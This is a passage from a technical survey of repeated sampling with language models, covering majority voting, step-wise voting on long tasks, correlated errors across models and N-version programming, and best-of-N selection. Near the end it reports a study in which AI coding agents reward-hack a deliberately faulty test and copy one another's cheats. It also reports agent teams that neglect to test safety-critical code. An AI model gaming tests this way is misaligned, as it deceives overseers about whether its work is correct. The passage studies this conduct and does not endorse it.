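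Voting nevertheless raised average accuracy slightly over a single attempt, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because most of the losses were small and some of the gains were large. If a model gets a question right on 20% of its attempts and the vote reduces that to zero, the question counts as harmed, but one question that rises from 35% to 100% makes up for three such losses. The headline percentages therefore mostly reflect that these models' most common answer to a GPQA Diamond question is usually wrong.

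Even that small gain is uncertain for Qwen. Bahuguna set aside 151 of the questions to test predictions fixed in advance, and on those Qwen scored 31.8% with or without the vote. Llama's single-attempt accuracy is barely above the 25% expected from random guessing, so the Qwen result is more informative.

A lopsided vote was not a reliable sign that the answer was right, though many users treat it as one. When at least 75% of Qwen's attempts agreed, the leading answer was right only 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, lower than when the attempts disagreed more. Bahuguna also tried using agreement to decide when to stop voting. The system made eight attempts, accepted the leading answer if it had at least 75% of them, and otherwise went on to 64. This was as accurate as always using 64 votes and needed about two thirds as many attempts, so it saved compute but did not avoid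 the harm.

In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested even smaller models, a half-billion-parameter Qwen and a one-billion-parameter Gemma. They ran each at ordinary precision and in a compressed 4-bit version, on 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 from MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. For each problem, they compared one greedy answer with a vote among five sampled answers.

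The vote corrected a wrong greedy answer on 4% to 12.5% of problems and replaced a correct one with a wrong one on 3% to 10.5%. It raised accuracy in seven of the eight combinations, by 1.5 to 7 points. In the eighth, the compressed Qwen model on MATH-500, accuracy fell from 12.5% to 9.5%. In that single run, the vote made 14 correct answers wrong and eight wrong answers correct, a split that chance alone could easily produce.

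The harm here also seems to have a different cause. In 80% to 90% of the harmful cases, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes, and in roughly half of them the correct answer was among the samples and lost. With so few votes, chance decides many outcomes that a larger vote might get right. On many of Bahuguna's questions, by contrast, the model's most likely answer is wrong, so more votes make that answer more likely to win. Yang and colleagues expect a larger vote to reduce the harm, though they did not test one, and they make no claim about larger models.

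### Do stronger models have the same problem?

The convergence theorem applies to a model of any size. Greater ability reduces the number of questions on which the most likely answer is wrong, but it can also make the remaining errors more uniform. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, separated these two effects with the Qwen3 models, which can use the same weights to answer with or without reasoning at length first. Althoubi ran the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions in both modes on 1,171 problems from five benchmarks, with eight attempts at each problem.

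Althoubi measured how strongly errors cluster by computing the chance that two wrong attempts at the same problem give the same answer. If n attempts are wrong and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, this chance is the sum of n_a(n_a − 1) over all the wrong answers, divided by n(n − 1). For example, if three of five wrong attempts agree and the other two each give a unique answer, the chance is 6/20, or 30%.

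Reasoning raised this figure in all ten comparisons. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it rose from 30% to 49% on MATH-500 and from 61% to 74% on GPQA Diamond. When Althoubi kept only the problems that both modes got wrong at least twice, the figure still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems left. Without this restriction, part of the rise might have come from the reasoning mode failing on fewer and perhaps odder problems.

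At the same time, reasoning cut the share of problems on which fewer than half of the attempts were correct from 37% to 14%. On these problems, wrong attempts that agree can outvote the correct ones. The two effects roughly canceled, so across the eight models in the study, eight votes removed about a quarter of single-attempt errors on MATH-500, whether or not the models reasoned first. Voting still helps reasoning models, although they make fewer errors and those errors are more likely to agree.

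Weighting votes by confidence did not help in the remaining cases. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on all eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations reliably beat a plain vote. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

There is less evidence on larger commercial models, but it supports the same conclusion. Althoubi cites measurements by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions where more than 80% of its attempts agreed. The figure is rough because the data came from separate runs by students, who did not record the exact model version. Bahuguna cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered financial questions correctly about nine times in ten. When the models were wrong, they usually gave the same answer to differently worded versions of the question, with 60% of the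 errors having a consistency of at least 80%. Rewording a question differs slightly from resampling the answer, but it should make wrong answers vary at least as much.

So the rates of harm in the small models probably don't apply to the strongest ones on the same questions, though the same mechanism applies to questions that are hard for the stronger models. Voting on a mixed workload is likely to give a modest gain on average, but near-unanimity on the hardest items doesn't prove that the answer is correct.

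Replacing the majority vote's answer can introduce errors. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), a study of three open reasoning models on competition mathematics, calls an override a rescue when it corrects a wrong vote and a regression when it spoils a right one. Choosing a different answer from the existing samples had limited value because the correct answer was often not among them. Further reasoning, running a program or asking another model can produce the missing answer, but these methods differed in how many correct votes they overturned.

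### Voting on each step

Voting on final answers fails for long tasks. If an agent has to make 1,000 moves in a row and gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the whole task without an error about once in 23,000 attempts. No practical number of attempts would produce two matching correct answers.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) apply voting to every step instead. Their system, MAKER, divides a task into the smallest possible steps. Several fresh model calls attempt each step, seeing only what they need for it, until one answer leads every other by a margin of M votes (written k in the paper). The system then commits to that answer and moves to the next step. Because voting stops early when the votes agree, this rule avoids the calls that a fixed number of votes would waste on easy steps.

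The accuracy of this rule has a simple formula if we assume that the correct answer, with probability p, has a single wrong rival with probability 1 − p. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the correct answer M ahead. It contains j wrong votes and j + M correct ones, so its probability is p^(j + M) · (1 − p)^j. Now flip every vote. The flipped sequence ends with the wrong answer M ahead and has probability p^j · (1 − p)^(j + M). The first is more likely than the second by a factor of (p/(1 − p))^M, and this factor is the same for every such pair. The odds that the correct answer wins are therefore (p/(1 − p))^M to 1, which makes the chance of getting the step right

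1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^M).

A single rival is the worst case, since wrong votes that scatter are easier to beat. For a task of s steps, the chance of no error at all is this expression raised to the power s. Here is what that means for a task of 2^20 − 1 steps, or 1,048,575, when each call is right 99% of the time:

| Margin M | Chance of a wrong step | Chance of no error in the whole task | Average votes per step |
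|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | effectively 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | effectively 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

Requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote makes an error about 99 times rarer and adds about one call per step. That is enough to make the whole task almost certain to succeed when it would otherwise probably fail.

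By the same formula, the margin M must be at least ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p), rounded up, to finish s steps without error with probability t. For a long task this is close to ln(s / ln(1/t)) / ln(p/(1 − p)), so the margin grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. At p = 99%, a task 1,000 times longer needs a margin about 1.5 votes larger. Each vote increases the correct answer's lead by 2p − 1 on average, so a step takes roughly M/(2p − 1) votes. If one call costs c, the whole task costs about c · s · M/(2p − 1), which grows in proportion to s · ln(s).

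This result depends on small steps. If each call handles m steps at once, all m must be right for its vote to count toward the correct answer, and the compute needed rises by a factor of about 1/p^(m − 1), where p is the accuracy per step. At p = 99%, the task takes nearly three times as much compute with 100 steps per call, and about 23,000 times as much with 1,000.

Before voting, MAKER also discards any response that is too long or badly formatted and makes a new call, because confused responses in early experiments tended to ramble or break the required format. If a share v of responses survives, this takes 1/v times as many calls on average, but the surviving responses are more often right.

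### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Earlier work had found that leading models could reliably solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but that their success rate fell sharply as the number grew.

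Each call received the rules, the current position, the previous move and a strategy for choosing the next one. It returned its move and the resulting position, which the vote compared as a pair. The team first measured the error rates of several models on a sample of steps and used the cost law to pick the cheapest. Reasoning models had no decisive advantage on steps this small, and GPT-4.1 mini was the most cost-effective of the commercial models. With a voting margin of three, it completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

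Most steps needed only the first three votes, as the theory predicts. For responses of ordinary length, the error rate was on the order of one in 1,000. At that rate, the formula gives about a 35% chance of an error-free run with a margin of two and 99.9% with a margin of three.

That calculation assumes that all steps are equally hard, which wasn't quite true. If errors had been spread evenly, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps in the whole run. Without the filters for length and format, this happened on many more steps. The filters hardly changed the average error rate, since few responses were long enough to trigger them, but they removed a good part of the repeated errors. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time.

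Step 10,241 took 18 votes. The wrong answers in the printed examples came from reading a list of disks from the wrong end, which put disk 14 on top of a peg instead of disk 2. The correct answer eventually won, but the vote was close, and an error at this one step could have ruined a run of a million moves.

The main limitation is that Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, because they wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan reliably, separately from whether they can devise one. A short computer program can also solve the puzzle, so the result matters as a demonstration of error correction. Most long tasks have neither a known strategy nor such small, uniform steps. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers had the model divide up the work itself, with votes on the divisions as well as the answers. It reached a perfect score on multiplying five-digit numbers and about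 95% on six-digit ones. This is a start on the planning problem, though multiplication has an obvious way to break it down.

### Steps on which the vote loses

The formula for step accuracy has the same 50% threshold as Condorcet's theorem. If p is 40% on some step and the wrong votes agree, a margin of three gives the correct move a 23% chance of winning, and a margin of ten gives it less than 2%. The task will then usually fail at that step, even if every other step is perfect.

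In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a puzzle where this happens. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue checkers face each other on a row of 2n + 1 cells, and the player must swap the two groups by sliding and jumping. The shortest solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for n = 13, which is thousands of times shorter than the solution for the 20-disk tower. As in the Hanoi experiment, the prompt contained a winning strategy and each call made a single move.

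On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every step. On Checkers Jumping, most steps were nearly free of errors, but a few had error rates above 50%, for o4-mini at n = 12 and above and for GPT-5.2 at n = 15. The models mostly chose the right move but wrote down the new position incorrectly, dropping or adding a checker in a long row of the same color. On each hard step that Pushkin and Abbé print, all the wrong outputs were identical, which is the worst case for a majority vote.

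Their remedy, LEAD, lets the model look a short way ahead. For each step, the system collects several independent single-move answers and accepts the move if they all agree. Otherwise, it asks for sequences of eight moves, some starting from the current position and some from the position before it. It discards any sequence from the earlier position that contradicts the move already made. Each remaining sequence counts as one vote on the current step, and voting continues until one answer leads by three.

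Starting earlier helps because a step that is hard as the first move of a response can be easy later on. GPT-5.2 got its hardest step at n = 15 right half the time when it started at that step, 74% of the time when it started one step earlier, and every time when it started two steps earlier. Pushkin and Abbé also suggest that writing out future positions lets the model detect and fix contradictions.

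The table shows the share of 50 runs that solved the whole puzzle. The voting column uses MAKER's rule with a margin of three, but not its filters.

| Model | n | Moves | One call per step | Voting on each step | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
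| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 224 | 0% | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 255 | 0% | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 288 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

Voting took Qwen3-235B from no successes to a perfect score at n = 14. But voting can fail abruptly, and longer tasks aren't always more likely to fail. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved 16-checker puzzles almost every time but never solved 15-checker puzzles, because the shorter puzzles contained a step on which the model kept making the same mistake. The hard steps differed between models, so a mix of models might get past some of them.

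Lookahead makes some models slightly less accurate on easy steps, and Qwen3-235B did better with plain voting on the 14-checker puzzle. LEAD also used about four to six times as many tokens as voting in most of the measured settings, and 21 times as many for GPT-5.2 at n = 17. The two methods were therefore not compared at equal token use, although giving plain voting more tokens would not help on a step where the most common answer is wrong.

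The errors in this puzzle also came partly from the experiment's rules. Pushkin and Abbé did not let the models use tools, and a few lines of code would update the board without losing a checker. When code can carry out a step, running it is better than voting on it. The finding matters more for steps that need judgment, which code can't carry out and which are less likely to be uniformly easy.

The bad steps are hard to find in advance. Meyerson and colleagues checked for repeated errors on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, about 1% of the 20-disk task, so the sample would have missed a single bad step 99 times out of 100. Some of these steps show up during the run because the votes disagree, and LEAD depends on that disagreement. But if all the first votes agree on the same wrong move, LEAD accepts it without looking ahead.

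## Failures that repeat across attempts and models

On the hard steps of Checkers Jumping, a model makes the same mistake so often that voting selects it. Across a set of tasks, failures can cluster on the harder ones even when attempts at each task are independent. Adding other models helps less than it would if their errors were unrelated, since they tend to find the same tasks hard and often give the same wrong answers.

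### Independent on each task, correlated across tasks

Suppose a model answers questions that each have two possible answers. It is right 80% of the time on 90% of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest, and nobody knows which ones are hard. A single attempt is right 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% of the time. With enough votes, the majority is right on all of the easy questions and wrong on all of the hard ones, so accuracy stops at 90%. If the model had a 74% chance of being right on every question, enough votes would raise accuracy to 100%.

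The attempts at each question are independent, but a wrong first attempt is evidence that the question is hard. The hard tenth of questions produces 8 of every 26 wrong attempts, so after one wrong attempt, the chance that the question is hard rises from 10% to 31%, and the chance that the second attempt is also wrong rises from 26% to 38%.

The *intraclass correlation*, r, measures how strongly results cluster by task. It is the variance of the success rate across tasks, divided by m(1 − m), where m is the average success rate. It is 0 if all tasks are equally hard and 1 if every attempt at a task ends the same way. For our questions it is 0.0324/0.1924, or about 0.17.

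Clustering makes votes worth less. Among n independent votes, the share of correct ones has a variance of m(1 − m)/n. With correlation r, the variance across tasks is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The *effective number of votes* is therefore

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With r = 0.2, 20 votes are equivalent to about four independent votes, and no number of votes can be equivalent to more than 1/r, or five.

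This formula describes the variance of the vote share, not the accuracy of the majority. The table compares three sets of two-answer questions with the same average success rate. The last two sets also have the same r and therefore the same effective number of votes.

| Success rates in the set | r | 1 vote | 5 votes | 21 votes | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74% on every question | 0 | 74% | 89% | 99% | 100% |
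| 80% on nine tenths, 20% on one tenth | 0.17 | 74% | 85% | 90% | 90% |
| 92% on one half, 56% on the other | 0.17 | 74% | 80% | 86% | 100% |

In the third set, accuracy rises slowly but keeps rising with more votes, because the correct answer is the most likely one on every question. In the second set, accuracy rises quickly and then levels off. An evaluator who knows only m and r can't predict which will happen, because that depends on the share of questions the model usually gets wrong.

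### N-version programming

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In the late 1970s, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which several teams independently write the same program from one specification. The system runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. Engineers already used redundant hardware in this way, since parts that wear out separately rarely fail at the same moment. Avizienis conjectured that programs written separately would rarely produce similar errors at the same point, and acknowledged that the method depended on this.

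Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million random inputs. Six never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 127 expected if failures were independent, and eight versions failed together on two of those inputs.

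Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, and rounding makes this fail in borderline cases. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for these faults. The common faults they had analyzed all involved programmers from both universities.

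Voting still removed about 94% of failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) reports an average failure rate of about 700 per million inputs for one version and 40 per million for three versions with a vote. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about one failure per million for three. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of about 40.

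Avizienis and his former students blamed the result on a casual development process. Knight and Leveson replied that a NASA-led group had since found the same dependence in 20 programs written with a method similar to the critics' own.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why programs written separately don't fail independently. Let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose version would fail on input x. Two versions written separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Across all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is the average of θ², which equals the square of the average of θ plus the variance of θ. If the versions failed independently, the chance would be just the square of the average, so the variance would have to be zero, meaning every input is equally hard.

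This is the same calculation as for our two-answer questions, with programmers in place of attempts and inputs in place of questions. Two attempts are both wrong on 10% of those questions, which equals 6.76% (the square of 26%) plus a variance of 3.24%.

When the target is very high reliability, even a little variation in how likely inputs are to cause failures can greatly increase the number of versions needed. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented examples, a single version fails on two inputs in 10,000, and 99% of inputs never cause a failure. Getting the majority vote below one failure in a billion takes 17 versions, whereas five would be enough if versions failed independently. In another example, adding versions beyond seven makes the system less reliable, because the majority becomes more likely to fail on inputs that over half of all programmers get wrong.

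Coding agents have made extra versions cheap, which has revived the idea. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with agents from five vendors, who wrote 23 programs in each of three languages. The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) compares the number of inputs on which at least two programs failed with the number that independence implies:

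| Programs | Expected joint failures per million inputs | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal (1986) | 127 | 1,255 |
| Agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| Agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs failed together less often than the students' did, but the excess over the rate expected if failures were independent was greater in Pascal and Rust. The nearly equal totals in the last column suggest that mostly the same inputs caused failures in all three languages. If so, asking for the program in another language adds little protection.

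### Different models, the same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models from different companies make different mistakes. Using two large collections of multiple-choice results, they looked at the questions that each pair of models both got wrong and counted how often the two wrong answers matched.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
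|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, by about two points on Helm and seven on HuggingFace. A shared architecture added about eight points on HuggingFace. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. This matches the finding that reasoning makes a single model's wrong answers more uniform.

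When a strong model is wrong, a second strong model can't be relied on to disagree, whether it is voting or reviewing the first model's answer. Two strong models still don't necessarily make more joint errors in total than two weak ones, because both are wrong on fewer questions.

Some of the agreement comes from bad test questions. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of over 12,000 questions. Every pair shared wrong answers more often than chance would predict. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same "wrong" option, and on six of those, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such questions are rare, so they can't account for most of the correlation. They may partly explain why the correlation rises with accuracy, though, since faulty questions make up a larger share of the errors as models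 improve.

### Two attempts to pool models

Voting across models has two separate problems: the models' errors are correlated, and weak models dilute the votes of strong ones. Both appear in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. The models' accuracy ranged from 58% to 90.5% and averaged about 75%.

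The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the four-option questions. If the models had been independent and each right 75% of the time, the vote would have been right on about 98%, even if every wrong vote had gone to the same option. But models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but lucky guesses inflate that figure because there were so many models and only four options.

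The majority vote of 15 models beat the average model by almost ten points, and only four of the models did better than the vote, so voting would help someone who doesn't know which model is best. Manrique and colleagues are too harsh when they conclude that voting does not help because the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, beat the vote by six points. Someone who already knew to use that model would lose by voting, and part of that loss comes from giving the weakest model as many votes as the strongest.

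Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured the correlation directly in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They used Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. Fifteen open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters gave about 2.5 million answers to 529 questions. The study measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1.

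The error of each answer can be split into the model's average error on that question, which all of its answers share, and a remainder that varies from answer to answer. Averaging can remove only the remainder. Across questions, the shared part made up 91% of the variance for the median model, a percentage known as the intraclass correlation. The remainders of two teammates' answers were almost uncorrelated, so the attempts were independent on each question.

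With r = 0.906, the formula gives 30 answers the weight of 1.1. The measured gain was just as small. For the median model, averaging 30 answers reduced the error of a single one by 1.7%. If each model's errors had been centered on the true value of each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. (For an average of numbers, unlike a vote, the effective number of answers does say something fairly direct about accuracy.)

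Answers from different models were less alike, with a correlation of 0.59. Even at that level, 30 answers would provide only as much information as 1.7 independent ones. All the models also overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this bias explained only about a sixth of their shared error.

These figures probably understate what current systems could gain. The models were small, had no extended reasoning and worked with short answers. Fermi questions also depend more on knowledge than on calculation, and a model that doesn't know a quantity may misjudge it in the same way every time. The gains from self-consistency on arithmetic show that r can be much lower on other tasks.

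### What makes failures less alike

Mixing models helps if different tasks are hard for each one. Suppose three models each have the 80% and 20% success rates from our example. If the same tenth of the questions is hard for all three, accuracy still levels off at 90% when their votes are pooled. If the hard tenths don't overlap, at least two of the three models have an 80% success rate on every question, so the average is never below 60% and accuracy reaches 100% with enough votes. Two models would not be enough, because their average success rate is 50% on any question that is hard for one of them. Voting is then a coin toss on those questions, and overall accuracy stays at 90%.

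Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's theory to versions written with different methods. If versions from the two methods fail on input x with probabilities θ_A(x) and θ_B(x), the probability that one version from each method fails on the same randomly chosen input is the product of their average failure probabilities plus the covariance of θ_A and θ_B. The covariance can be negative if inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, and the versions then fail together less often than independent ones would.

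Accuracy and variety both matter when choosing a group of models. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves that if models made independent errors, the best group of a given size would be the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, a less accurate model can help the group more than a strong one that repeats the group's mistakes. On medical questions, general knowledge and movie reviews, choosing models by how much new information each one added worked better than choosing the most accurate ones.

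They also derive a floor for the error of any group, however large. In their model, a hidden score determines whether each answer is wrong, and part of that score is common to all the models. If every model has an error rate ε and every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the error of an unlimited group is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For models that are wrong 20% of the time, the floor is about 3% when ρ is 0.2 and 12% when ρ is 0.5. Even the best possible rule for combining the answers can't get below it. The floor is the share of questions so hard that most of the models get them wrong.

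On the Fermi questions, a mix of five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams of copies of each model, but it did not reliably beat a team of copies of its best member. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried 4,928 mixtures, and none was significantly better than a team built from the single most accurate model. Together with the Colombian result, this suggests comparing any mixed group with its best member, because the average member is too easy to beat.

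Simpler ways to vary the attempts had little effect on error in the same study. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 more than quadrupled the spread of the answers but changed a team's error by about 1% at most. Averaging removed the extra spread, but the center of the answers moved no closer to the truth. Giving each of five models a different template for breaking down the question reduced error by 4.6%, but the researchers tried so many prompt changes that this could be chance.

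A tool helps only if it supplies what the attempts lack. In one variant, the models listed the factors and a calculator multiplied them. Error rose by about half an order of magnitude, because the models had chosen the wrong factors and no longer had an intuitive overall estimate to keep the product within bounds. Adding a list of reference values increased the error further. On Checkers Jumping, by contrast, the mistakes were in copying out the board, which code would have done correctly.

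Giving models new evidence could change which tasks are hard and may be the most promising remedy, but these studies barely test it. Several of the hardest Colombian questions depended on a document missing from the prompt or on a court ruling too recent for the models' training data, and more votes can't supply either. Manrique and colleagues recommend giving models access to legal sources, but they tested all the models without it. Retrieval could also introduce a new shared failure if every attempt reads the same misleading document.

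### When agents read each other's work

In the cases so far, no attempt influenced another. Many agent systems deliberately let agents build on one another's results, so attempts can fail together even on a single task.

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested debate by letting teams of five copies of a model see each other's Fermi estimates and revise them over two further rounds. The spread of answers within a team fell by 93%, but the shared error hardly changed. In a second set of runs, agents that saw only their own previous answers improved at least as much. Unanimity after a debate is therefore much weaker evidence that an answer is right than unanimity among agents that have not seen each other's answers.

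Agents can also pick up misconduct. *Reward hacking* means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail, and told them not to write code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

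When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier submissions, each labeled accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. If the 7% rate applied equally to every problem, a majority of ten agents working separately would cheat about once in 50,000 times. If all ten had seen an accepted cheat, a majority would almost certainly cheat.

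Agents copied cheats even when the record labeled them rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, and the record labeled nearly all the others rejected. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat went on to cheat themselves. Labeling a cheat accepted made copying much more common, possibly because agents took the label as permission. They may have copied rejected cheats as well because the record gave them working code for a test that no honest solution can pass.

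Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the unlabeled work of six neighbors. One agent in each network cheated in every round by design. Among the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. On a second problem, though, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Communication can also spread corrections. With one cheater on the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 after one honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test, and to two after a second warning. A warning was much less effective once the cheat had been accepted in the record, and 82% of agents still cheated. The model also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

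Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem had a faulty test, so these percentages don't predict how often cheating spreads in ordinary work. They still give a reason to keep attempts separate until the selector has compared them, because a shared record of accepted work can turn one mistake by the checker into many identical submissions.

Agents that divide up a job can fail together without copying anything. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, in which one manager assigned parts of a program to eight coders. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a cost goal that made this impossible, so they had to choose how to balance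 the two.

The teams' programs caught fewer cases than the programs of single agents running the same model. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 for two Opus models and at most about five for the other two models. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at three points, so a model with a small gap on one task can have a large gap on another.

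Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent does its own part and leaves the whole to others. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it missed patients, or to fix the problem when they did notice. Across all five models, single agents' 24-point advantage shrank to four points after the researchers accounted for these three behaviors. For the recommender, the explanation held consistently for only one model.

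Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best results came from making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file, and having the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. In repeated sampling, such a team counts as one attempt, however many agents it contains.

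## Picking the best attempt with an imperfect scorer

In *best-of-N*, a scorer rates each of N attempts and the system delivers the one with the highest score. The scorer is usually a prompted language model or a *reward model*, which is trained to predict the quality of a response. Unlike voting, which needs many attempts to share an answer, best-of-N can deliver an answer that only one attempt reached. This makes it useful on hard tasks, where correct attempts are rare.

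With a perfect scorer, the selection gap would be zero. Real scorers make errors, and picking the attempt with the highest score makes those errors matter more, because that attempt is likely to be one the scorer overrated.

### The cost of random errors

Let Q be an attempt's true quality, measured in standard deviations above the average attempt. The scorer outputs S = Q + E, where E is an error independent of Q. In the simplest case, Q and E are both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Since they have the same distribution, each accounts for half of any score on average.

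The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest of 100 scores averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55. On average, half of that is quality and half is error, so best-of-100 selects an attempt about 1.8 standard deviations above average in quality. A perfect scorer would select one about 2.5 above.

More generally, if the scorer's errors are normal, the gain in quality is ρ times what a perfect scorer would achieve, where ρ is the correlation between score and quality. Here ρ is 1/√2, so this scorer achieves 71% of the gain. A perfect scorer would need only 16 attempts to do as well as this one does with 100. The difference in attempts is this large because the best of N draws improves very slowly as N grows, roughly as √(2 ln N).

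### When more attempts do harm

With normal errors, extra attempts always help a little. That changes if very large errors are more common than very high quality. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 has a flaw that gives it a higher score than any normal attempt, although its true quality is only average. An example might be a fluent proof with a hidden gap. The chance that none of N attempts has the flaw is 0.999^N, and otherwise a flawed attempt wins. The table shows the average quality of the delivered attempt:

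| Attempts | Perfect scorer | Normal errors | Normal errors, plus one attempt in 1,000 that fools the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

In the last column, quality peaks between 100 and 200 attempts. By 10,000 attempts, best-of-N is no better than choosing at random, and it would be worse if the flawed attempts were worse than average. Someone who checked the scorer on 100 typical attempts would probably not see the flaw.

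Researchers call this decline *overoptimization*. The standard early reference is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the decline on grade-school math problems. As N grew, the reward model's scores for the selected answers kept rising, while the answers' accuracy rose at first and then fell.

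### How scorer error limits every method

Huang and colleagues also asked how well any selection method could do with an imperfect scorer. For a given prompt, the model produces response y with probability π(y). Each response has a true reward between 0 and 1 (their version allows a larger maximum), which is hidden from the method. The method can draw N responses and look up each one's score and its probability under the model. Its *regret* is the average true reward of responses drawn from some better target distribution π* minus the average true reward of the responses the method returns.

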